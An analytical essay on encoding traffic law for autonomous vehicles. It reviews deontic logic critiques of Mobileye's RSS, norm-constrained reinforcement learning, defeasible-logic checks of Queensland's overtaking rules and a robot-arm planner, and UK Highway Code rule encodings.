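The two obligations differ once a collision is unavoidable. No action then guarantees ¬φ, so the first obligation lapses. The second stays in force, and the car meets it automatically, because an agent cannot deliberately bring about something inevitable. This difference is easy to get wrong. In 2020 the same authors criticised the first version for remaining in force when nobody could meet it, and a year later they counted its lapsing as an advantage.

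The second version is attractive over long periods, when other drivers' behaviour means that hardly any action taken now can rule out a collision. But it is very weak. In the truck example, a car that keeps its speed does not ensure a collision, since the truck may keep its speed too. The car therefore meets the second version even though avoiding a crash depends on what the truck does. Any tailgating car meets it for the same reason. The paper suggests that a lower-level controller, which makes decisions more often, could prevent the crash.

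Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's formula for rule 2 requires that whenever the car cuts in, it does so non-recklessly. This is equivalent to "always, no reckless cut-in", so what the formula forbids depends on what "reckless" means. The logic does not define the word, but Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, a page on the company's website, explains the rule in terms of a safe lateral distance. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave out rules 4 and 5 as too vague, although the 2017 paper defines the evasive manoeuvres that rule 5 calls for.

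Rule 3 is harder to formalize because a natural first attempt can give a car the absurd obligation to make other drivers yield, when it has no control over them. In that version, each car ought to see to it that it doesn't take the right of way, where taking it means proceeding without everyone else having yielded. So the car ought to ensure that it does not proceed or that everyone else yields. In this logic, if an agent ought to ensure "A or B" and A has become impossible, it ought to ensure B. A car that is sliding into a junction on a wet road and can't stop therefore ought to ensure that all the other drivers yield.

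The authors' repair uses g for "the car has been granted the right of way" and p for "the car proceeds":

⊙[α cstit: □(¬g → ¬p)].

They describe this as a more passive attitude, in which a car without the right of way stays put. But "if not g, then not p" is equivalent to "g or not p", so the same inference applies. If the car can't help sliding into the junction, and the obligation still holds, it ought to see to it that it has the right of way. The repair puts the other drivers' behaviour into a single proposition, but the problem remains. The weaker form from rule 1, in which the car only refrains from deliberately taking the right of way, would avoid this absurd duty, but it would also let the car drive into a junction whenever the others might still yield.

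Traffic would stop if no car ever had the right of way, so the paper adds a group obligation that the cars together ought to see to it that one of them gets it. The obligation doesn't specify which car, but RSS does, by assigning priority to routes and letting traffic lights change that priority. RSS also requires a car with a green light to brake for another car stuck in the junction, if there is still enough room to do so.

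### Assertive driving: a duty or a permission

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not want cars to wait for a gap so large that nobody else has to react, because they thought this would block traffic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas turned this into a sixth rule. In 2020 they wrote it as an obligation that a car wanting to change lanes ought to refrain from deliberately waiting until another driver lets it in. They stressed that RSS sometimes requires a car to force its way in. In 2021 they wrote the rule as a permission instead, so a car that waits to be let in breaks only the 2020 version.

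The permission seems closer to the original, which rejects the view that careful drivers must never affect anyone else. It also fits Mobileye's current description in *RSS Explained*, where RSS is a layer separate from the decision-making software and allows "cautious but assertive" manoeuvres within a defined safety envelope. Such a layer can rule out manoeuvres, but it does not make the car choose an assertive one.

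Permission in this logic is weak, however. The authors define "α may see to it that A" as the absence of an obligation to see to it that not-A. They explain it as meaning that α can ensure A without violating any obligation, but the definition doesn't require that α can ensure A. In the truck example with the 9, the car has no obligation to avoid a collision, so by definition it may see to it that there is one, even though it can't ensure a collision, because the truck may hold its speed.

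### Accidents between other cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious criticism of RSS is that it allows a car to facilitate accidents between other people. In one of their examples, a car brakes repeatedly, the driver behind does the same, and a third driver runs into the second. In the other, a car suddenly crosses two lanes, and a startled driver swerves into somebody else.

Let φ now stand for an accident between two other cars. The derivation runs:

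1. [α dstit: φ] means that the car deliberately sees to the accident, which the authors read as facilitating it.
2. [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]] means that the car refrains from facilitating it.
3. [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]] means that the car refrains from refraining.
4. In Horty's logic, formula 3 is equivalent to formula 1.
5. RSS accepts formula 3, because it makes a car responsible only for potential accidents between itself and others. It therefore accepts formula 1.

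The equivalence is a theorem, but granting that RSS accepts formula 3 already amounts to granting the conclusion. That premise is based on two remarks about "star-shape calculations" in the 2017 paper, where Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors explain that a car can work out its limits with respect to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest, without the limits ever contradicting one another. Both remarks are about computation, and neither gives a car permission to make other people crash.

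RSS weakly permits whatever it doesn't forbid, but its silence about refraining is not the same as formula 3. In most driving, nothing the car can do would guarantee that the other two cars crash. The car then does not deliberately bring about the accident. It does not refrain either, because refraining requires an alternative, and for the same reason it does not refrain from refraining.

In the paper's example, a car that brakes repeatedly makes an accident more likely but does not ensure it, because the third driver might well stop in time. The formula [α dstit: φ] does not fit this example, since it is true only if the accident occurs in every history that the action leaves open. A formula with a probability would be better, such as "the car sees to it that the accident has at least a 20% chance", which Expected Act Utilitarianism can express.

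RSS gives third parties some protection. An evasive manoeuvre must stay within the car's limits with respect to all other road users, and the limit on braking protects the driver behind. A sudden move across two lanes would often break the limits on sideways distance, but gentle repeated braking breaks none of these limits.

Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, discussed a similar case in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017). An aggressive merge makes the driver behind brake, swerve into another lane and hit someone. Shashua calls this a "butterfly effect" and says that the model must be proved free of it. But the 2017 proof assumes that everyone responds properly, and a driver who swerves into another car does not. In the same article, Shashua mentions "blame transitivity", under which whoever starts a chain of events would be responsible for all the resulting collisions. He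 raises it as a way to let a car escape one crash by causing another, and says that he and his co-authors chose to leave it out. So RSS probably does have the gap that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas identify, but one can find it by reading the model's rules, and the derivation adds little.

### How obligations carry over in time

A specification needs to cover what a car should do after it breaks a rule. In the 2020 paper's example, a car can stay behind a slower one or pull out into the opposite lane and risk a head-on collision. Staying behind has the higher value, so the car ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, the best histories from then on are those in which it returns to its lane, and it ought to do so within two time steps. This second duty is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and it doesn't contradict the first because the two apply at different moments. It doesn't need a separate rule, but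 someone has to choose values that produce it.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that a car's duty can lapse from one moment to the next. A car that ought to see to it that φ holds at the next moment may no longer have a duty to see to it that φ when that moment comes. This can happen if the car took a worse action in the meantime and is now in a part of the tree where the best remaining actions don't lead to φ. A duty to bring something about eventually can lapse in the same way, even if the car could still bring it about.

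The inference becomes valid if the car acted optimally, but then it adds very little information. The car's optimal action guaranteed φ, so φ is true at the next moment whatever the car does, and the car can no longer break the duty that carries over.

Leftover duties are the more useful case. Suppose a broken-down car ought to switch on its hazard lights now or one second later. If it does not do so now, it clearly ought to do so a second later. The derivation of this works only for models that satisfy an extra condition: whenever the car has failed to do the first thing and can still ensure the second, all its optimal actions must ensure the second. The designer therefore has to build the leftover duty into the values.

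### Checking a highway controller

Engineers usually describe a controller as an automaton, a finite graph of states with actions leading from one to another. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a weight to each transition and a way of combining the weights along a run into a value. If the weight is the time to collision, for example, the value of a run could be the smallest weight on it, and the best run is then the one whose closest call is least close. Their model-checking algorithm decides whether the car has a given obligation in a given state:

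1. For each action available in that state, find the lowest and highest value of any run that begins with it.
2. Discard an action if its highest value is below the lowest value of some other action.
3. Use an ordinary model checker to test whether every run that begins with one of the remaining actions satisfies the content of the obligation.

Step 2 does not always agree with the definition of dominance. If the 4 in the truck example were a 6, braking would still dominate, because 8 is greater than 6 and 5 is greater than 0. But the values for keeping speed would run from 0 to 6 and those for braking from 5 to 8. Because these ranges overlap, the algorithm would keep both actions and find no obligation to avoid a collision. The algorithm agrees with the definition if the truck is part of an unpredictable environment, but not if the truck is an agent with its own choices.

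One test of the algorithm used a published controller that lets a car join and leave a highway. In the model, a reckless driver can cause a collision in almost any state. The car can get onto the highway, can reach the exit within four steps, and has at least one future without a collision. But because the car can't guarantee alone that it will avoid collisions, it has no obligation to avoid them, except in the state where it has given up on entering.

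More surprisingly, it does not even have the obligation to avoid collisions given that no collision ever occurs. The algorithm uses the condition only to select which histories to compare when it looks for the best actions. Those actions must then guarantee the outcome in all their histories, including those that violate the condition. In Åqvist's systems, by contrast, "given A, it ought to be that A" is always true. The paper defends its result on the ground that avoiding a collision takes both drivers.

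They then added a second car to the model, so that a collision happens only if the first car refuses to yield and the second drives aggressively. They tried two sets of weights, the first of which strongly favours yielding. These are the results for the state in which the car passes the entry to the highway:

| | Original model | Second car, yielding favoured | Second car, not yielding also optimal |
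|---|---|---|---|
| Ought to avoid a collision at the next step | no | yes | no |
| May refrain from deliberately waiting for the right of way ("assertive") | yes | no | yes |
| May deliberately ensure that it doesn't wait ("aggressive") | no | no | yes |

The original model satisfies the permission for assertive driving only trivially. Every run from that state waits for the right of way, so the car has no alternative to waiting and never waits deliberately. In the other two models, the assertive and aggressive permissions are either both absent or both present. The formulas were meant to separate acceptable assertiveness from aggression, but in these tests they do so only in the original model, where the result is trivial.

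The weights had another side effect, which matters if the vehicle is an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. The original model permits this. In the second model, making polite cruising the only optimal action removed this permission in one of the highway states.

### Having an obligation and meeting it

The algorithm checks whether a car has an obligation, but a car can have one without meeting it. In the first truck example, the car ought to avoid a collision even if it keeps its speed and crashes. A car with no such obligation might still never hit anything. A car that always takes an optimal action meets its obligations, because they are what all the optimal actions guarantee.

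A positive result therefore shows the designer that a controller which perfectly maximises these values will behave as required. This is a useful test of the values, but regulators ask for evidence that the car's actual behaviour complies. The word "obligation" is also a little misleading here. The law forbids drivers to run into the truck however much they value arriving early, whereas in this logic changing a value from 4 to 9 removes the duty.

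### Obligations for learned policies

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, by trying to collect as much reward as possible over time. An obligation that concerns only the present action doesn't suit such a system well, since the policy also determines everything it does later. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore introduced strategic obligations in 2024. An agent has a strategic obligation to bring about a result if following any optimal policy from then on guarantees that result.

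The paper's example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital. It gets 10 points at the hospital and loses one point everywhere else, so it learns to take the shortest route. Because of the wind, each move succeeds only 70% of the time. The designers also want the drone to avoid a playground, which they can write as an obligation to do so with a probability of at least 75%. The paper gives one algorithm that checks whether a system has such an obligation and another that adjusts the policy until it satisfies the formula. It favors this over changing the rewards, which it argues becomes more arbitrary as moral conflicts multiply.

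*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) builds the constraint into the learning. The reward represents only the mission, and the norm is a separate formula that must hold with at least a minimum probability. The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies this requirement. In each state, it considers only actions that keep the probability of satisfying the formula high enough, and it switches to the one with the highest expected reward if that is an improvement.

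For the car behind the truck, the norm might be to avoid a collision with a probability of at least 99.9%. If the truck brakes more than once in a thousand times, keeping speed is forbidden whether it is worth 4, 9 or 900, so a high reward can no longer cancel the norm. Makarova and Abbas say that engineers often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of components and from a wider argument about acceptable risk.

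This departs from Horty's idea that obligations come from values. The paper tries to preserve the link by supposing a second, hidden reward that is maximised by satisfying the norm. But it never constructs this reward, and it concedes that a logical formula might be needed to specify which histories should score well. In that case the hidden reward seems superfluous.

They prove that, without random exploration, the algorithm ends with a policy that satisfies the formula and that no permitted change of action in a single state can improve, but a much better policy may still exist. In one test, a robot on a small grid had to reach a target with a probability of at least 30%. The algorithm settled on a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best permitted policy had a value of 78.71. Occasional random choices helped, but when the robot also had to avoid a hazard, the algorithm found the best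 policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. The two test problems had four and six states, and neither involved driving.

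## Queensland's overtaking rules in a logic of exceptions

Traffic laws often forbid something and then list cases in which drivers may do it. Temporal logic can express this, as in the German motorway rule that excuses a driver for three seconds after a cut-in, but each exception has to be written into the rule's formula. Defeasible Deontic Logic keeps a ban and its exceptions as separate rules and records which prevails. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues used this logic in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules* (2022) to check whether simulated driving complied with the Australian state's law.

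### Rules that other rules can defeat

An encoding in this logic consists of facts, rules and a ranking of the rules. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) defines these parts:

- A fact is a statement that the program takes as true in the case at hand, such as "the car ahead is stationary".
- A strict rule, A → B, has no exceptions. If A is a fact, B is beyond dispute. "A motorbike is a vehicle" is a strict rule.
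- A defeasible rule, A ⇒ B, supports B unless contrary evidence defeats it.
- A defeater, A ⇝ B, never establishes B and can only block the opposite conclusion. A dirty camera lens, for example, could block the conclusion that the road is clear without showing that something is on it.
- The superiority relation, r > s, means that rule r prevails over rule s when both apply and their conclusions conflict.

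A conclusion can be a plain statement, or a duty, ban or permission written with the operators O, F and P. To establish one, a program goes through three steps:

1. Find a rule for the conclusion whose conditions hold.
2. Collect all the rules for the opposite conclusion.
3. Rebut each of these, by showing either that one of its conditions fails or that a stronger rule on the other side applies.

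If two applicable rules conflict and neither ranks higher, the program draws neither conclusion.

The logic also has a compensation operator, ⊗. O(a ⊗ b) means that a is obligatory and that, if a fails, b becomes obligatory in its place. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) chose the logic for *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* partly because this operator lets an agent break its first obligation and still remain within the law.

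### A ban with four exceptions

Australians drive on the left and normally overtake on the right. Section 141 of the Queensland Government's *Transport Operations (Road Use Management—Road Rules) Regulation 2009* (2009) forbids drivers from overtaking to the left of another vehicle, with four exceptions. The ban does not apply to people on bicycles or personal mobility devices such as e-scooters.

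Bhuiyan and colleagues show their method on the simpler section 140, which forbids overtaking unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. They write a ban without conditions and a permission with these two conditions, and rank the permission above the ban. Section 141 fits the same pattern. With L for "the driver overtakes to the left of the vehicle ahead", and leaving out a few details such as U-turns, one can encode it as:

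- ban: driver not on a bicycle or mobility device ⇒ F L
- a: multi-lane road, safe to overtake in a marked lane on the left ⇒ P L
- b: vehicle ahead turning right and signalling, safe on the left ⇒ P L
- c: vehicle ahead stationary, safe on the left ⇒ P L
- d: motorbike lawfully filtering past slow or stationary traffic ⇒ P L
- ranking: a > ban, b > ban, c > ban, d > ban

Subsection (1A) adds a restriction on c. It is not safe to pass a stationary vehicle on the left if the driver could, with reasonable likelihood, strike a pedestrian or rider who is on the road or about to enter it. This can be a strict rule:

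- e: vehicle ahead stationary, person likely to be struck → not safe on the left

The encoding depends on a legal judgement about whether the exceptions in "must not ... unless" grant a permission or only lift the ban. An engineer who prefers the second reading can write a to d as defeaters, which block F L without establishing P L.

Whether b is a defeater or a permission matters when section 140 also applies. Suppose the car ahead is turning right and there is room on its left, but a truck hides the approaching traffic. Section 140 then forbids overtaking on either side. If b is a defeater, it removes only the ban in section 141, so section 140 still forbids overtaking. If b is a permission, it conflicts with section 140, and the program cannot determine whether overtaking is allowed until someone ranks the two.

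Bhuiyan and colleagues' encoding of section 142 creates a similar conflict. The section only forbids overtaking on the right of a vehicle that is turning right and signalling. The encoding adds a general permission to overtake on the right, which a prohibition then has to override when the driver lacks a clear view.

### Three drivers on the left

The first driver is on a road with one lane in each direction and passes a slower car on its left. The condition of the ban holds, so the program has an argument for F L. The four exceptions are the possible counter-arguments, but none applies because the road has no second lane, the car ahead is neither turning nor stationary, and the driver is not on a motorbike. The program therefore concludes F L and, since L is a fact, reports a breach.

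The second driver comes up behind a car that is slowing down and signalling to turn right. There is enough room on the left, so b supports P L. The ban's condition also holds and supports the opposite, but b ranks higher, so the program concludes P L and not F L. Shea-Blymyer's worry that a defeasible logic might not distinguish a violation from an exemption does not arise here, because the first driver's record contains a ban and the second driver's contains a permission.

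If the car ahead has instead stopped to let a pedestrian cross, exception c does not apply and the ban holds. Exception c requires that passing on the left be safe, and rule e establishes that it is not, because the pedestrian is about to step in front of the second driver's car. Even if the driving software uses a defeasible rule that a gap of a certain width is safe, that rule cannot outweigh rule e.

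The third driver breaks the ban like the first, and the question is what this driver has to do next. Let D stand for "the driver keeps a sufficient distance from the vehicle being passed". An engineer could write the duty as

driver not on a bicycle or mobility device ⇒ O(¬L ⊗ D).

Initially, the driver ought not to overtake on the left. Once L is a fact, the program records a breach and derives OD. This second duty applies only after the driver has breached the first, so the contradiction in Chisholm's paradox does not arise. If the driver also passes too closely, that is a second breach, and the chain contains no further duty.

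The chain gives the right duty, but the duty doesn't depend on compensation. Section 144 requires everyone who overtakes, lawfully or not, to keep a sufficient distance, so an ordinary rule, "overtakes ⇒ O D", is enough to produce it. The chain also implies that a driver who keeps the distance has made up for overtaking on the left, which is doubtful. The regulation contains no such provision, and the driver still faces a fine of up to 20 penalty units, the unit in which Queensland sets its fines. The ⊗ operator is better suited to laws that accept a second-best outcome.

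### Who decides what is safe

Exceptions a, b and c all depend on whether overtaking on the left is safe. Bhuiyan and colleagues use a database to decide this. They built two ontologies, which are structured descriptions of concepts and their relations, one for the vehicle's behaviour and one for its surroundings. Together these have 63 classes and 96 properties, and are refilled with driving data every 0.05 seconds. A program runs prepared queries on the database to decide whether each elementary statement in the encoded law is true.

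To check a statement such as whether the driver is riding a bicycle, the program only has to look up the type of vehicle. Checking whether a car can safely overtake in a marked lane takes more work, because the program has to calculate both a safe distance and a safe lane change. The researchers wrote 694 queries for the overtaking rules, based on their own study of the regulation and on methods from traffic research.

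The logic handles exceptions, as Bhuiyan and colleagues say. They also credit it with handling vagueness, but they settle the vague terms in their queries, and a monitor in temporal logic could use the same queries.

Queensland's lawmakers have set one such threshold themselves. Section 144 requires a driver to pass other vehicles at a distance "sufficient" to avoid a collision or obstruction. Section 144A, added in 2014, defines a sufficient distance from a bicycle as at least 1 m where the speed limit is 60 km/h or less, and at least 1.5 m where it is higher. An engineer can use these numbers for bicycles but has to choose a distance for passing cars, because the rules don't specify one.

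Different people also encode the same text differently. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* describes encoding as a form of legal interpretation and cites an earlier experiment in which coders encoded the same copyright provisions very differently. It proposes fixed patterns for naming statements, such as subject, predicate and object. Two groups of four people applied these patterns to Australian copyright law and agreed considerably more than the coders in the earlier experiment. Such patterns can make encodings consistent, but teams that follow them can still misread the law in the same way.

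Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center use the term "congruence problem" for the question of whether a traffic rule means the same in the system as it does in law. Their paper appears in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer 2022). Another paper in that volume, by Bhuiyan, Governatori and others, contains a small example of the problem. Its encoding of section 140 places the operator for "forbidden" in front of "not overtake", which literally forbids drivers from not overtaking and so obliges them to overtake everyone. The comment beside the encoding gives the intended meaning, but a program would not have read it. The version in the validation paper is correct.

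### Forty manoeuvres in a driving simulator

To test the method, Bhuiyan and colleagues scripted 40 overtaking manoeuvres across eight traffic scenarios in the Advanced Driving Simulator at Queensland University of Technology. The tests covered only the overtaking division of the regulation, sections 140 to 145.

The program checks each manoeuvre every 0.05 seconds and declares it illegal if it finds a prohibited action at any check. In one example, a car overtakes on the right in 11.1 seconds, which gives 222 checks. At the 118th, 5.9 seconds in, the car fails to keep a safe distance from an approaching vehicle, so the program declares the whole manoeuvre illegal. This standard is strict, since one faulty measurement would make a lawful manoeuvre count as illegal. The verdict also comes too late to help the driver, who at 5.9 seconds is already overtaking and needs to know whether to continue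 or drop back.

Each scenario had one clearly legal, one clearly illegal and three borderline manoeuvres. The researchers set the thresholds for "borderline" themselves. If the program calculated a safe distance of 10 m, then 9 m and 11 m were borderline, while 1 m and 20 m were clear.

They then asked 32 licensed drivers, eight of them driver trainers, to judge videos of the manoeuvres. Each trainer judged 20 videos, and each of the other drivers judged 10.

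| Manoeuvres | Judgements | Disagreements with the program | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 160 | 27 | about 84% |
| Borderline | 240 | 95 | about 59% |

Participants also gave reasons when they considered a manoeuvre illegal. Their reasons matched the program's in about 86% of the clear cases and 59% of the borderline ones.

The result for clear cases is decent evidence that the encoding contains no gross errors. The borderline result is harder to interpret. Participants agreed with the program 59% of the time, close to the 50% that guessing would produce, and Bhuiyan and colleagues conclude that these cases really are borderline. But the same figure could arise if people were quite certain and used a different threshold from the program's. If everyone considered 15 m the minimum safe distance, they would call both 9 m and 11 m illegal and agree with the program half the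 time. They would also agree with it about 1 m and 20 m, so the difference would not show up in the clear cases. To distinguish the two explanations, one would have to check whether participants disagreed with each other about the same video.

The trainers served as experts, but the paper counts their disagreements together with everyone else's, so it does not show whether they agreed with the program more often than the other participants did. They are also experts in teaching people to drive, not in deciding cases. Some participants, including trainers, rejected one manoeuvre because the car overtook on the left. Bhuiyan and colleagues attribute this to ignorance of the law, since overtaking on the left is lawful in Queensland. But section 141 allows it only if an exception applies, so the participants presumably overlooked the exception.

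The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the participants' poor knowledge of the rules. That may be right, but if drivers' judgements are too unreliable to count against the encoding, their agreement with it is also weak evidence in its favour. A panel of traffic lawyers or magistrates would have been a better test.

### The same logic in control of a robot arm

A checker that runs after the drive cannot prevent a violation. In September 2026, Waldner and colleagues, again including Governatori, used Defeasible Deontic Logic to constrain a planner as it chose its next action. The planner controlled a simulated robot arm rather than a vehicle. The arm pushes a 9 cm cube to the opposite side of a grid of nine cells, each about 13 cm wide. The law forbids the cube to enter the centre cell, which is often on the shortest route.

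A coloured sign creates the exception. When the sign is yellow, the cube must first visit a checkpoint cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and a stronger rule permits the centre cell. Otherwise, the sign turns red and the arm must stop. A further rule uses the compensation operator: the cube ought not to be in the centre ⊗ it ought to leave for the nearest legal cell. The second duty is a real second-best, because a cube already in the centre can do no better than leave.

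The arm sees only a camera image and its own joint positions. For each push it considers, a learned model predicts what will happen, and a small additional network, called a probe, reads the cube's position from the prediction. The legal program takes these positions as facts. Waldner and colleagues compared three ways of using its conclusions, with 400 runs for each:

- The "realistic" agent ignores the law.
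- The "social" agent discards every push that the law forbids.
- The "deviant" agent may break the law if this brings the cube sufficiently closer to its goal.

The social agent obeyed the law in 64.7% of its runs, about 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. But it reached the goal in 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the realistic agent, mostly because a violation turned the sign red and stopped it. The social agent did respond to the exception, entering the centre on 7.4% of its opportunities when entry was forbidden and 53.5% when the sign was green.

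They also tested changing the law during a run. After the third step, they turned the sign white and added a duty to return to the starting cell. In 152 of the 400 runs the cube was in the centre at that moment, and in 112 of those it had been there with permission. The new duty brought the cube into a legal cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs.

The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, which might be fast enough for a car, but the planner took 12.5 seconds per push, which would be too slow.

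### False facts

The social agent broke the law in more than a third of its runs, although an agent that discards every forbidden push should hardly ever do so. Waldner and colleagues attribute most of these violations to what they call the grounding isomorphism gap, in which errors in perception and prediction supply the logic with false facts. The predicted position of the cube was wrong by 3.1 cm on average, and in the worst 1% of cases by at least 19 cm, more than the width of a cell. The program might then approve a push because the cube was predicted to land in a legal cell, when it would actually land in the centre.

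To measure the effect, they gave the same agent the cube's true positions from the simulator. It then obeyed the law in 93% of runs, so errors in perception and prediction account for about 28 percentage points of the violation rate. They also treated the cube as larger than it is, so that the agent kept a margin from the forbidden cell. A 4 cm margin raised the share of law-abiding runs from 64.7% to 88.7%, and the agent reached its goal more often, but this margin is too small to cover the rare errors of 19 cm.

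False facts also trigger duties that do not apply. The rule about leaving the centre came into force 129 times for the social agent, and in 68 of these cases the cube was not in the centre. On a road, a car with the same fault would brake or pull over to correct a violation it had not committed, which could endanger the driver behind. A count of violations would not include this error, because the car has broken no rule. Engineers can find it by checking the legal program's log, which lists the rule that fired and the facts behind it, against the true positions.

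### One ban, four measurements

The second gap remains even with perfect perception. "The cube must not be in the centre cell" sounds unambiguous, but it could refer to the midpoint of the cube or to any part of it. It could also apply to the whole path or only to the moments between pushes when the cube is at rest. Waldner and colleagues call this the ontological isomorphism gap: one legal conclusion has several faithful translations into geometry. They rescored the same runs for this one ban under all four readings:

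| What has to stay out of the centre, and when | Realistic | Social | Deviant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, at rest | 35.2% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Midpoint, whole path | 13.8% | 94.8% | 55.7% |
| Any part, at rest | 13.0% | 83.3% | 49.7% |
| Any part, whole path | 11.3% | 65.5% | 44.8% |

The social agent either obeys the law almost perfectly or breaks it in a third of its runs, depending on how the ban is read, and the text of the ban does not settle which reading is correct. The arm did not replan under each reading, so the table shows how much the verdict varies, not how the arm would have behaved under a different instruction.

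Waldner and colleagues want each rule to come with the measurement its drafters had in mind. A rule that people apply with a tape measure has to be nearly as exact as one written for a machine, and the Queensland Government's regulation already specifies measurements in places. Under section 150, a driver is over a continuous edge line on the left of the road if the vehicle is "completely or partly" to the left of it, so the midpoint does not matter. Under section 144A, the distance to a cyclist runs from the furthest point on the left of the car, including anything that projects from it, to the furthest point on the right of the bicycle or its rider, including a pannier bag but not a flag on a stick.

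## The UK Highway Code as executable rules

Unlike Queensland's overtaking rules, which are all legally binding, the UK Highway Code, the official guide for British road users, mixes law with advice. Rules containing "must" or "must not" restate legal duties, and a driver who disobeys one commits an offence. Most rules contain "should" instead. Ignoring one of these is not an offence in itself, but courts can use it as evidence, for instance when deciding who is liable for a collision.

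Under rule 171, for example, drivers must stop at a stop sign, as section 36 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires. Under rule 170, drivers turning into or out of a road should give way to pedestrians who are crossing it or waiting to cross.

Standard deontic logic has no operator for the advice that the Highway Code marks with "should". If an engineer uses the obligation operator O for both "must" and "should", a driver who doesn't wait for a pedestrian at the kerb has done the same kind of wrong as one who ignores a stop sign. If the engineer encodes only the "must" rules, the first driver has done nothing wrong. Three British projects have dealt with this in different ways.

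### A restricted English with only "must"

Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, proposed a restricted form of English for traffic rules and tried it on the Highway Code and the Vienna Convention. They wanted a text that people without training in logic can read and that a program can later turn into formulas. A rule in this language has the form

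IF [situation], you MUST / MUST NOT: [action], UNLESS [exception].

Many of the words for situations and actions come from standard vocabularies that engineers also use to describe test scenarios, which makes it easier to find or generate scenarios that test a given rule.

The language has no "should". Rule 162 advises drivers to make sure of three things before overtaking, including that the road ahead is "sufficiently clear". In Irvine and colleagues' version, drivers MUST be sure that the road is clear, which is stricter because it turns advice into a duty and drops "sufficiently". Rule 227's advice to keep well back from the vehicle in front in wet weather also becomes a MUST.

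The fixed form makes clear which condition belongs to which action, but it still allows vague words. An author may write that the distance to a junction is "sufficient" or that it is more than 10 m, and both are valid in the language. Irvine and colleagues point out that only the second can be verified as written. A rule that requires the driver to "be aware" of something can never be verified, because nobody can measure a system's awareness.

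### An adviser that keeps both words

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, kept the distinction between duty and advice. Their program, the Rules of the Road Advisor (RoTRA), is separate from the driving software. The vehicle sends RoTRA a description of its situation, and RoTRA returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" or "should". The vehicle then decides what to do. This separation puts a country's rules into one replaceable module and lets an inspector check whether a vehicle follows the advice without seeing the manufacturer's source code.

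The researchers analysed all 307 rules of the Code by hand. They left out those that make no sense for a driving system, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split some of the others. This gave them 313 rules in Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and if-then rules and the computer searches for a way to derive the answer to a query from them. Each RoTRA rule has a context (standard driving or an emergency), a set of beliefs, a set of intentions and a set of labelled actions. A rule applies if the vehicle is in that context and reports all of the rule's beliefs and intentions.

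Suppose a vehicle has left a foggy area with its fog lights still on. It reports, among other things, that visibility is clear. RoTRA returns a duty to switch the fog lights off and three general duties: to drive with care and attention, to show consideration for others and not to drive dangerously. In a speed test with 15 beliefs and one intention, the program took about a millisecond to return a result.

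The rules on fog lights also use a third word, "may". Under rule 226, drivers must use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, which generally means below 100 m, and may use fog lights as well. Rule 236 forbids fog lights at all other times. Neither project has a label for permission. RoTRA changes the "may" to a "should". Irvine and colleagues' version of rule 236 makes fog lights compulsory in thick fog, much as a formula for Chinese law turned the permission to turn right at a red light into a duty. It also limits the ban to times when there is some fog, so it does not forbid fog lights on a clear night.

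| Situation | Highway Code | Irvine and colleagues | Collenette and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fog, headlights on, fog lights off | lawful | breaks a MUST | ignores a "should" |
| Clear night, driver turns fog lights on | unlawful | breaks no rule | breaks a "must" |

Collenette and colleagues tested RoTRA with simulated cars on a simple grid. One car followed all the advice. Another, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the advice labelled "must" and otherwise tried to finish as fast as possible. Both obeyed traffic lights, but the second car stayed in the overtaking lane after overtaking and made a right turn in front of oncoming traffic. The researchers would fail it in a driving test, although they describe its driving as technically legal.

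The car's driving can't have been fully legal, because Collenette and colleagues also say that it violated the duties of care and consideration, which RoTRA labels "must". The violation had no consequence because nobody had defined what the two duties involve. Collenette and colleagues suggest that following the more specific "should" rules can partly stand in for these duties. If that is right, much of the Code's advice spells out what the vague legal duties require, and a program that omits the advice also misrepresents the law.

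RoTRA does not check whether the actions it returns conflict. In the Code's implicit ranking, a police officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. Collenette and colleagues noticed this ranking but did not encode it, though a superiority relation like the one in the Queensland project could express it. They expect a vehicle to prefer a "must" to a "should", but this preference cannot resolve a conflict between two binding instructions, such as when an officer waves the vehicle through a red light.

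The design also depends on the vehicle to report its situation truthfully. Collenette and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently in a test environment.

### The careful and competent driver

British law will require more than obedience to the "must" rules. The Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Act requires the government to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, and the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out a draft. The principles must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The transport secretary must have particular regard to the principles when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

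The first of the draft's ten principles is that vehicles should use the road "in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code". Its explanation lists traffic laws, speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions, but not the Code's advice, so it is unclear how much weight the Code's "should" rules will carry. If the whole Code counts, Irvine and colleagues' MUST may turn out closer to what the authorities expect of autonomous vehicles than to what the law requires of human drivers.

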